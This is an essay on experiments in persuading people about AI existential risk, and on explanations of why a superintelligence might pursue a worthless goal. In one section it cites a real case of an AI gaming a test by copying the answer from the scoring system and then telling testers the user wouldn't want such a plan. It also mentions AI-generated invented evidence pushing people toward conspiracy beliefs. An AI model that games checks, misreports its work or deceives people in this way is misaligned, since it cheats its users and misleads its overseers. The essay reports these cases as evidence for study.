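In 2016 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the popular blog Slate Star Codex, asked his readers to read an essay and rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. According to his post *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, the last digit of each person's birth date decided which of five essays they read. Four explained why AI might be dangerous. The fifth, the control, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. About half the participants also gave a rating before reading.

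Average concern rose by about 0.5 points. Readers of the AI essays were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of the control essay, but the four AI essays did not clearly differ in their effect. When Alexander asked again a month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

The control group makes this experiment better than several later ones. Birth dates are also a reasonable substitute for random assignment, since people born on one day of the month are no more likely to fear AI than people born on another. But the participants were unusual. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate, and 60% already knew it fairly well. Most presumably liked Alexander's writing, and one commenter suspected that some had agreed with the essays out of politeness. Alexander had tried to limit this by not asking half of them for an initial rating, so they had no earlier number to raise.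 The commenter pointed out that this doesn't help if people are more willing to accept a claim from someone they like.

The result after a month is also less certain than it looks. Another commenter noted that 3,627 people took the first survey and only 2,347 took the second. If people who found the essays silly were less likely to take the second survey, the effect would seem to last longer than it did.

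Alexander also asked how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile to humanity, which is about the closest any of these studies came to measuring the objection. The average answer rose from 6.4 out of 10 before reading to 6.8 after, so many of his readers seem not to have expected intelligence to make a machine safe even before they read anything. The question is an imperfect measure, because a paperclip maximiser would be dangerous without being hostile to anyone.

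People can also believe in the risk without being very concerned about it. A reader looking through the data found four people who gave the highest possible ratings to human-level AI arriving this century, turning hostile and winning, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Perhaps they thought nothing could be done about it.

### Which arguments did people find convincing?

Alexander compared four long essays that covered much of the same ground, while AI Impacts tried in 2024 to compare separate arguments. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

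AI Impacts tested ten real arguments and a control. It introduced the control like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the control was only about how much AI might contribute to making music.

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate for the real arguments rose by about 1.3 percentage points, a small change that may be due to chance. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 7% of the time.

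People rated the music argument more compelling than eight of the ten real arguments, although all eleven averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. It ranked lower for raising people's estimates, but still above two real arguments. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from "random noise".

Some of the changes in people's estimates were probably noise. AI Impacts collected the estimates with a text box, a slider or a set of buttons, and estimates changed much more in both directions with the slider, since it is hard to select the same number twice. Some answers were also hard to interpret. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

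The arguments that raised people's estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. They were that people with far more power might choose terrible futures, that AI could help people make catastrophic tools, and that events might move too fast for anyone to manage. Arguments about new agents ranked lower, such as that AI would be like a second intelligent species, or that people will build capable machines whose goals conflict with ours.

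We would expect this order if many people held the "too smart" objection, since they could still worry about what people will do with AI. The order would be useful evidence if it were reliable.

### Could 500 people rank eleven arguments?

They almost certainly couldn't. The main round had 500 participants, or about 45 for each argument. The smallest difference that 45 people can reveal depends on how much individual changes vary, which AI Impacts doesn't report. Suppose the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was 15 percentage points, which is plausible for a question on which most people don't change their answers and a few change them a lot.

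Researchers conventionally aim for an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the difference they are looking for is real. With *n* people in each of two groups and a standard deviation of *s*, the smallest difference that meets this standard is about 2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*). For *s* = 15 and *n* = 45, it is 8.9 points.

| People per argument | Smallest difference a poll would reliably find |
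|---|---|
| 45 | 8.9 points |
| 300 | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 2,100 | 1.3 points |

A poll of this size could reliably detect a difference between two arguments only if it was at least about nine points, and the average effect of all the real arguments was only 1.3 points. Detecting a 1.3-point difference would take about 2,100 people per argument, or roughly 23,000 for all eleven. With a less cautious standard deviation of 10 points, the poll could detect differences of about 6 points, and detecting a 1.3-point difference would take about 930 people per argument.

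The number of comparisons is also a problem, because eleven arguments form 55 pairs. Even if all eleven had the same effect, about one pair in twenty, or two or three in total, would differ significantly by chance.

The ranking could still be right, and AI Impacts never claimed much for it, calling the poll "small and scrappy". But a campaigner who used it to choose arguments would do little better than choosing at random.

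### What happened when people saw counterarguments?

In its first poll, which had far fewer people than the main one, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument without answering them. After seeing these counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. This confused AI Impacts at first, because many of those who lowered their estimates also said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from the second poll and the main one, and estimates rose overall in both.

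Chance is a poor explanation for this. If the 28 people whose estimates moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would have occurred only about once in 80 tries. But AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments or not, so something else that changed between the polls might explain the difference. The polls also can't show that the arguments backfired, because no group gave two estimates without reading anything in between.

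It does fit general research on messages that raise objections and leave them unanswered. It also needn't reflect badly on the participants, since a person who reads a claim followed by several reasons to doubt it may sensibly end up doubting it.

### Why did expert opinion do so badly?

Of the ten real arguments, the argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising people's estimates. AI Impacts found this interesting because people constantly use that argument in public. The poll can't rank arguments reliably, so its last place may be due to chance, but a commenter offered a good explanation for it.

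The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to human extinction. The participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who had guessed 11% therefore had a good reason to lower their estimate, and would have become less worried because the argument had informed them.

Warnings from experts can also fail if people don't trust the experts. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

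For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering. This is encouraging for people who want to use a real incident instead of the paperclip story.

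But the August groups contained different people, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, for instance by adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Engagious gives no figures and doesn't say how many people took part. The account of the attack may well have made the difference, but confirming that would take an experiment that randomly assigned people to one script or the other.

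### Do headlines and videos work?

The largest randomized study, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. They tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

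Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. There was little support for the complaint that such headlines distract people from immediate harms, since people stayed more worried about those harms than about existential risk whatever they read.

These are the most trustworthy numbers on AI risk in this section, because the groups were large and random and Hoes and Gilardi published their hypotheses in advance. Still, the result is somewhat fragile. In the third experiment, they also asked about capability on a ten-point scale, and the increase was 0.31 points. That is proportionally smaller, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They also admit that their question about capability may have mixed up how likely a catastrophe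 is with how bad it would be.

A headline can remind people that some scientists are worried about extinction without giving them an argument for why a brilliant machine would pursue a worthless goal.

Longer material seems to have a bigger effect, but the evidence is weaker. In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, showed each of ten news articles and videos about AI to 50 people, for a total of 500 Americans and Dutch people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

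That is five times the rise in the AI Impacts poll, but Georgiadis had no control group. Some people might have raised their estimates just because they had spent several minutes thinking about extinction, or because the survey's purpose was obvious. Georgiadis also reports that awareness rose in 40% of participants, meaning that they moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it. That measure counts these people but doesn't subtract those who moved AI down, so it would show some success even if the articles and videos did nothing.

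### What happens at a live event?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys from before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, bringing in objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end.

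About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

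| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all.)

The pattern makes sense, because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. Only ten people called themselves experts, which is too few to show that experts see flaws in the argument. Eight of the ten didn't move, and none moved up. If experts were as likely to move up as people who had read a great deal, a group of ten would still contain nobody who moved up about one time in twelve.

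In the table, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards people who knew less tended to give higher ones. The newcomers may have learned something that the experts had taken into account years ago. Or perhaps one good speaker can persuade people more than the argument justifies, and those who have read more widely are harder to persuade.

We can't tell which from the study, partly because it had no control group that answered the survey twice with an unrelated lecture in between. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unimpressed, the reported average rise would be too high. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker was Soares, who also co-wrote both the book and the paper. These weaknesses don't make the numbers wrong, and the paper acknowledges most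 of them, but somebody with less at stake needs to repeat the study.

The audience was also far from typical. It had come to hear about a book with an alarming title, and its average estimate was already about 50% before Soares spoke. Nobody knows how the same talk would affect people who thought AI risk was ridiculous.

An audience in Toronto heard both sides in June 2023, when Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Before the debate, 67% of the audience thought it did, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end. The screen showed 61% agreeing, but the organizers had to collect votes by email, and Munk Debates (2023) reports that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions.

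LeCun and Mitchell won by the rules of the contest. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, by a writer who openly sided with the losers, suggests they won because Mitchell's points were easier to follow, such as that people have always been afraid of new technology. But we might see a drop of about three points even if both sides had argued equally well, because Bengio and Tegmark had twice as many supporters to lose. If one person in ten on each side had switched, their support would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%.

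### Does persuading people make them act?

Campaigners usually want people to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or write to a politician, and an argument that changes people's minds may be bad at getting them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make people act. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which presented four of the messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

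Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth out of six.

This doesn't mean that people rejected the messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues measured something closer to willingness to sign a petition than to belief. Someone convinced that AI could kill everyone might do nothing because he can't see how a petition would help, while someone with no opinion about superintelligence might sign one to protect children from chatbots. Their method also forces people to choose, so some theme had to come last, even if all six would have moved people to act.

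Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organizations that campaign or advise on public communication, go further than their evidence when they suggest that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the idea of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found that a few headlines were enough to change people's ratings. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and thought it was up to them to retrain. Yet messages about jobs did best in a test meant to find out what would make people act. The team doesn't report how many respondents went on to do anything.

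Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people on other political subjects. They measured opinions and real behaviour, such as signing petitions and giving money to charity. The chatbots changed both, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the chatbots that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. If the same is true of arguments about AI risk, campaigners can't learn what will get people to act from studies that measure only belief or concern.

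People can also feel that a danger is close without wanting the government to act on it. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories about their own lives under a future policy or disaster, with an AI suggesting how to continue. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the story began with a 14-month wait for a specialist because the government had cut funding for training. In another, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the writer's daily life.

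For comparison, some participants read a story on the same subject by an expert, and others used the same AI to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The Harvard study and the one by Georgiadis lacked this second comparison, which shows how much people's answers change just from spending a few minutes on an enjoyable task.

Compared with the irrelevant writing, the personal stories made both dangers feel much closer, by 0.80 standard deviations for science funding and 0.90 for satellites. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a smaller effect on science funding because it is the more polarizing subject. In that experiment, most of the effect was on people who knew little about the subject, as it was at Harvard.

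Engagious found that participants in its first focus groups supported six policies, including government tests of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So campaigners who want such rules may not need to talk people out of the "too smart" objection first.

### Has anyone tested an answer to the objection?

The objection came up in some of these studies, but nobody tracked how people responded to it. A commenter on the Toronto debate remembered Mitchell saying that a superintelligent AI "would know what we want", which is the comprehension version of the objection. According to the write-up, nobody on stage mentioned the orthogonality thesis by name. We can't tell from the votes whether anyone in the audience found Mitchell's point convincing.

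One of Alexander's four essays, by Lyle Cantor, answered the worth version directly. Cantor told the paperclip story, said the reader would surely expect such a clever machine to see that paperclips were a stupid use of the world's resources, and asked why the reader thought so. In the comments, he said he had assumed the vast majority of readers would object this way, and called the orthogonality thesis "the major obstacle" to persuading people about AI risk.

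That passage made one reader give up on the essay. She had grown up on science fiction and had never assumed an AI would think like a human, so she felt Cantor was talking down to her. She is only one person, and Alexander's readers knew more about AI than most people do. But her complaint shows that answering an objection before anyone has raised it can put off readers who never held it.

Cantor's readers at first became about as concerned as the others, but after a month they had lost more of that increase in concern than any other group. Alexander attributed this to noise. Several commenters had found the essay dry and academic, and Cantor estimated that it was only about a fifth as long as the others, so the larger drop may have had nothing to do with how the essay answered the objection.

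The closest thing to a direct test is a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. Wilson had 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, read one of four short texts and say how it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. One text reported the views of experts, another compared humans with a superintelligence, and a third told a story about people gradually losing control. The fourth explained that an AI pursues whatever goal it has, and that almost any goal gives it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

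Of the texts in these studies, this last one sounds most like an explanation of goal independence, and it defines intelligence much as Bostrom does. It was also the least effective, raising concern by an average of 1.24 points on Wilson's scale, compared with 1.88 for the story about losing control.

This result may well be luck, since each text had only 25 readers. Differences as large as those between the four texts would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Wilson also had no control group and asked people how much they had changed, which they may not know.

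If the result is real, the text's explanation may be part of the problem. According to the text, AI systems "interpret goals literally rather than understanding their spirit", like the genie in the lamp. Readers who use a chatbot every day have good reason to doubt this. The text is also meant to persuade people who think a superintelligence would know what we meant, but it makes the claim they already reject.

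## Which explanations of goal independence answer the objection, and which make it worse?

Better wording might have fixed the problem with Wilson's literal-minded genie, but other popular explanations of goal independence have similar gaps. Each helps answer one version of the objection but does little to answer the others, and some give the objector a new argument.

No experiment seems to have compared these explanations. We can tell from the arguments which version of the objection each one addresses, but most of the evidence on how they affect listeners is indirect, from research on how people respond to messages about other subjects.

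### Paperclips and genies

In the paperclip story, a superintelligence wants nothing except paperclips, and it takes people apart for materials to make more paperclips. This is a weak reply to the worth version of the objection because it only describes what the objector finds absurd. It also makes people wonder who asked for so many paperclips, which leads to the comprehension version, and who would build such a machine, which leads to the competent-designer version.

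Arbital's example of aliens who pay a million dollars for each paperclip is a much better answer to the worth version. It can be shortened to "If someone paid you a fortune for every paperclip, you could easily think of ways to make more. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could think of the same ways without being paid." Listeners can imagine doing this planning themselves without having to imagine that they are less intelligent or love paperclips.

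The example also helps with the suspicion that a machine with such a dull goal would be dull in other ways. Arbital argues that the machine could study physics without being curious, because it needs only to see, as well as we can, that physics will help it make paperclips later. It could pretend to be nice for the same reason.

A story in which the machine values paperclips the way we value people brings back the worth version of the objection. Listeners will picture two sides with rival values and ask why the more intelligent side can't see that ours are better justified. Arbital suggests describing a machine that considers only factual questions, such as how many paperclips each plan would produce. Such a machine has no opinion about the value of human life, so it isn't disagreeing with us. A moral realist can still reply that a mind so good at finding facts would find the moral ones too,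 and a two-sentence story can't settle that dispute.

The evidence on how people react to the paperclip story is anecdotal, and Lyle Cantor's essay can't show what effect the story had apart from the rest of the text.

People who use the genie explanation usually say that a superintelligence, like a genie, could give you exactly what you asked for, which may not be what you wanted. This has some force against the competent-designer version of the objection, because it reminds people how easily a sensible person can leave something out of a request. But offering it in reply to the comprehension version may be worse than saying nothing. Taking a request too literally looks like a failure to understand it, and the objector has just said that a superintelligence wouldn't fail to understand.

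Rob Bensinger's slogan suggests a better version of the genie explanation: "The genie knows exactly what you meant. It does something else because nobody managed to make it care." Stellar and Willer's result for socially intelligent wrongdoers gives this wording some indirect support, though nobody has tested it with a machine.

Choosing a good metaphor probably matters less than campaigners hope. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing persuasive messages. Across 91 comparisons, messages with metaphors were slightly more persuasive than messages without them, with an average correlation of 0.07. If half of all readers were persuaded, that correlation would mean about 53.5% of those who read the metaphor and 46.5% of those who didn't. Telling a story had an equally small advantage.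 But the literal-minded genie is an unusual metaphor, because it suggests something the speaker needs the listener to stop believing.

### Chess programs and competent machines

One explanation uses a chess program: "A chess program can beat every human alive without asking whether chess is worth playing. Making it better at chess doesn't make it want to feed the hungry." This addresses the version of the objection about whether a goal is worth pursuing, and in particular the idea that greater skill brings better goals. It is also true of programs that already exist.

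But a chess program doesn't know that anyone is hungry. Müller and Cannon would say that the example applies only to narrow machines, and that a machine able to think about the whole world could also think about whether chess matters. The example doesn't answer the comprehension version either, since the program understands only chess. It may also encourage the view, common among the AI researchers in Field's survey, that AI is a tool with no goals of its own. A listener who thought a superintelligence would know better may decide instead that it is just a program. I know of no test of this explanation's effect.

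Another approach is to replace the word "intelligent" by describing the machine as extremely competent rather than wise. It is very good at getting what it wants, but you can't tell from that what it wants. This should help people who object mainly because "intelligent" implies good judgment in ordinary English, as Sternberg's studies suggest it does for many people.

The best evidence on switching to the word "competent" is discouraging. Myers and Everett's participants expected a more intelligent AI to have better motives even after reading a definition much like Bostrom's, so a new word may not prevent that inference either. Stellar and Willer also found that people take bad behaviour as a sign of incompetence, which is a problem for "competent" in particular. Still, neither team tested the word in a story about a superintelligence, and the speaker loses nothing by using it.

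### Contraception and brilliant criminals

The comparison with evolution is less familiar: "Evolution gave us sexual desire because it led to children, and we now understand exactly how that works. We use contraception anyway." This is a good answer to the comprehension version, because everybody knows people who understand what sex is "for" and don't feel bound by it. It also addresses the self-correction version, because people who learn about evolution don't treat their use of contraception as a fault to correct.

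The same example can also support the worth version of the objection. An objector may say that evolution gave us the goal of spreading our genes, and that we became clever enough to see it was pointless and chose love and pleasure instead. By that reasoning, a superintelligence would see that making paperclips is pointless. The reply is that spreading genes was never our own goal. We wanted sex, company and children, and contraception lets us have more of some of those things and less of others. This is a good reply, but it makes the explanation much longer than two sentences.

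The comparison also doesn't answer the competent-designer version of the objection. Engineers can plan ahead and test a design before releasing it, which evolution can't do. As Carlsmith points out, engineers also work with models that have already learned the concepts the engineers want them to care about. A speaker may also lose listeners who disapprove of contraception or don't accept evolution. The example of artificial sweeteners would make the same point with less risk of an argument about religion.

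The worth version of the objection says that anything so clever would have better aims. Examples of clever people with bad aims address this directly, and anyone can supply one from history. One way to explain it is, "Plenty of brilliant people have had terrible aims. Their brilliance made them better at achieving them." Holden Karnofsky's examples of fame and sex are milder, and cover trivial aims as well as wicked ones.

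The comparison is limited because these people had aims we recognise, such as power or glory. It shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness, but not that intelligence is compatible with a completely alien goal. It may also lead the listener to picture a villain, to which Pinker and LeCun can reply that a machine has no reason to share our evolved urge to dominate.

Listeners may not even accept that the villains were brilliant. Someone who hears about a gifted scientist's crimes may reason the same way as the objection and decide that the scientist can't have been so gifted after all.

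### Machines that have already done it

A real case of reward hacking avoids many of these problems: "An AI that had to write a fast program took the answer from the scoring system instead. When testers asked about a plan like that, it said that the user wouldn't want it." This is probably the best short answer to the comprehension version of the objection. The listener doesn't have to imagine a machine that understands a request and does something else, because METR has observed one.

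Real cases also bear on the competent-designer version of the objection, which the thought experiments barely address. Pinker accepts goal independence, so the chess program and the contraception example give him no reason to change his mind. He trusts the engineers, and the attack on Hugging Face is evidence about whether that trust is justified.

Examples of cheating don't answer the worth version of the objection, though, because an objector can say that cheating on a test is the sort of thing a limited machine would do, and that a superintelligence would be above it. Others will think the cheating is a bug and expect somebody to fix it. A speaker should also admit that cheating was rare on most of METR's tasks, since listeners who discover this for themselves may wonder what else the speaker left out.

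Engagious thought its focus groups responded well to the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers in Gates and Burns's pilot study asked for empirical evidence. Neither result isolates the effect of a real case on the objection, but O'Keefe and Hoeken's review gives indirect reason to expect an effect. Messages with more evidence were more persuasive than messages with less, with an average correlation of 0.225, which would mean about 61% persuaded against 39% in the metaphor example. Including more evidence was also one of only two choices, out of 30, that the review suggests would help almost every time. For each of the other 28, a new study could plausibly find either a disadvantage or an advantage.

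### Should the speaker bring up the objection?

Whichever explanation speakers choose, they have to decide whether to mention the objection themselves, for example by saying, "You may be thinking that a machine that clever would know better." Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions an opposing argument. A two-sided message is refutational if it answers the argument and non-refutational if it doesn't.

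In *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990), Allen, Hale and colleagues used 17 different messages to test the conclusion of an earlier meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. Messages that refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, which were more persuasive than messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them. This pattern was consistent across the messages.

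Daniel O'Keefe's later meta-analysis, whose data O'Keefe and Hoeken report, covers 107 comparisons and about 20,000 people. On average, two-sided and one-sided messages were equally persuasive, with a correlation of −0.002. This average combines both types of two-sided message, so it is compatible with what Allen and colleagues found. Two-sided messages that left the objection unanswered did slightly worse than one-sided ones, with an average correlation between zero and about −0.05.

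Results also varied a lot between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken estimate that a new comparison would usually give a correlation between −0.28 and 0.27. So anyone who brings up the "too smart" objection should answer it, but shouldn't expect the answer to change the audience's views much. None of this research concerned AI. The closest evidence is the first AI Impacts poll, in which three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them after seeing unanswered counterarguments.

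An explanation may also introduce the objection to people who had never thought of it, or irritate them, as Cantor irritated one of Scott Alexander's readers. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, studied a similar worry about false news. Their participants read invented reports, such as one about a footballer who was missing an important match. Some read that a failed drug test was not the reason, although nobody had suggested that it was. If denying a claim makes it more familiar and therefore more believable, these people should have blamed drugs more often than people who had read nothing about a test.

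They didn't, either immediately or a week later. In a third experiment, Prike and colleagues chose stories that would make people distrust the correction, and found mixed evidence that it did harm. If this carries over to AI, introducing the objection to answer it is fairly safe as long as the audience trusts the speaker. It may be less safe for the heads of AI companies, since most Americans told Quinnipiac they don't trust them.

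### Could a bad explanation backfire?

A message backfires when it moves people away from its conclusion, compared with people who didn't receive it. A 2010 article by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea famous. In their first experiment, in 2005, 130 students read a news report in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. Some read a version that also described an official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. All the students then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them.

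The correction made no difference on average, but its effect depended on the reader's politics. Nyhan and Reifler modelled the effect as *a* + *b* × ideology, where ideology runs from −3 for strong liberals to 3 for strong conservatives. If, to use invented numbers, *a* is −0.1 and *b* is 0.3, the correction lowers a strong liberal's belief by 1 point, lowers a centrist's by 0.1, and raises a strong conservative's by 0.8. The real results followed this pattern, and the correction strengthened the belief among conservatives.

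Journalists later described this as people's usual response to facts they dislike. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, says the article never supported that description. Only two of its five studies found the effect. According to *Processing political misinformation*, the Iraq result had already disappeared when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test in 2006, and the correction made conservatives believe the claim less.

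Wood and Porter (2017) then looked for backfire on a larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired, even though they had chosen divisive issues, where backfire seemed most likely. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, failed to reproduce an earlier finding that repeating vaccine myths to correct them makes people believe the myths more. Nyhan now calls backfire "extremely rare in practice".

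Explanations of goal independence are therefore more likely to fail to persuade than to backfire. Even the story of the literal-minded genie may only bore the people it doesn't persuade. But unlike a correction about Iraq, which contradicts what the reader believes, the genie story can seem to confirm the objector's belief that the scenario needs a machine that doesn't understand us. The research on corrections doesn't cover messages that seem to support the belief they are meant to correct.

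Nyhan thinks a bigger problem is that corrections wear off. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 acceptance had fallen back to where it started. Politicians and broadcasters had kept repeating the false claim. People who accept an explanation of goal independence will likewise keep hearing from friends, and sometimes from famous scientists, that a superintelligence would know better.

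### Do reasons work better than stories?

Most of these explanations are stories or comparisons that contain an argument. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out which parts of a persuasive conversation change people's minds. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. An AI model summarized the belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with the AI.

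In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI argues against the belief with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| The AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants hear that it is a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants hear that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
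| The AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect, cutting it by about two-thirds. With that change, the AI still told people that the theory was false, but it relied far more on stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy. The other differences could easily be due to chance, since the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more.

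A second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a standard conversation and by 1.4 after an unrelated chat. A single written message that answered the participant's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, though the true figure could be below 60%.

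This is encouraging for anyone who wants to answer the objection in a short text, and it suggests giving people reasons that address what they said instead of a vivid picture and a warning. But a belief about a secret plot is usually a claim about events, which records can contradict. The comprehension and competent-designer versions of the objection are partly like that, because they include predictions about machines and engineers that we can check. The worth version is mostly philosophical, so no document will refute it. The experiment removed facts and reasoning together, so it doesn't show how well reasoning works when there are few facts to go with it.

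Neither experiment compared tailored messages with one that ignored the participant's own reasons. Tailoring may well have helped, but these experiments can't show that it did.

An earlier study from the same research programme gives a good reason not to judge an explanation by how many people it persuades. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (January 2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a model whose safeguards they had removed, belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it.

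One participant in a later experiment was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After talking to an AI that supplied invented evidence, this person was 99% confident. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected its false claims, lowered that confidence to 10%. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

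The fact that an explanation makes people more worried about AI doesn't show that they should be. The comparison to a literal-minded genie might persuade the most people, but it would still give them a poor idea of the problem. People who reject the objection after reading one good essay might accept it again after reading a good one by Pinker.

When told to use only accurate arguments, the AI in the January study raised belief in the theories by just 4.6 points but could still lower it by 11.0. Nearly all the theories were false, so an AI limited to the truth had much less to say in their favor.

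### What would a proper test look like?

A proper test would have to find out which version of the objection each person holds, because opposite effects could cancel out in the average. A genie story might make the scenario seem more sensible to people who hold the competent-designer version and less sensible to people who hold the comprehension version. If the two effects were equally strong and the groups were the same size, the story would appear to have no effect, like the correction in Nyhan and Reifler's first experiment.

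The researchers could begin by asking participants whether a superintelligence would keep pursuing a worthless goal, and why. No pollster seems to have asked this as an open question. Two people who don't know the purpose of the study would sort the answers into versions of the objection. Some participants will hold several versions, and many will hold none. The first *Just the Facts* experiment excluded nearly half the people who started the survey from its analysis because they didn't describe a conspiracy theory, so the researchers should expect to recruit far more people than they can use.

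Asking people for their reasons can make their beliefs harder to correct. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of messages that counter misinformation, found that corrections work less well when people have first come up with reasons for the false belief. Costello's participants still changed their minds after writing down their reasons, so the effect doesn't rule out persuasion. The researchers could reduce it by asking for reasons a week before the experiment, among other questions about technology.

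They would then randomly give each person a matched explanation, a mismatched one or a control text. Three explanations would be enough to start with. The AI that cheats and says the user wouldn't want it to cheat matches the comprehension version of the objection, the aliens who pay for paperclips match the worth version, and the faults that OpenAI's engineers missed match the competent-designer version. Each would also be the mismatched text for people who hold a different version. If a text worked only because it was well written, it would work about equally well for everybody.

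The control text should be just as long and also be about AI, but contain nothing about danger, like the argument about music in the AI Impacts poll. Several writers should produce a text for each explanation, so that the result doesn't depend on one person's style.

Many experiments have tested another kind of matching, which fits messages to people's motivations. Joyal-Desmarais, whose meta-analysis covers 604 of these experiments, argues that success depends on avoiding bad matches as well as finding good ones. Whether this also holds for matching explanations to the objection a person raises is an open question that the mismatched group would help to answer.

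After reading, participants would answer three sets of questions:

- **Understanding.** A superintelligence that only wants to count grains of sand learns that its makers regret giving it that goal. What does the text imply that it will do, and why?
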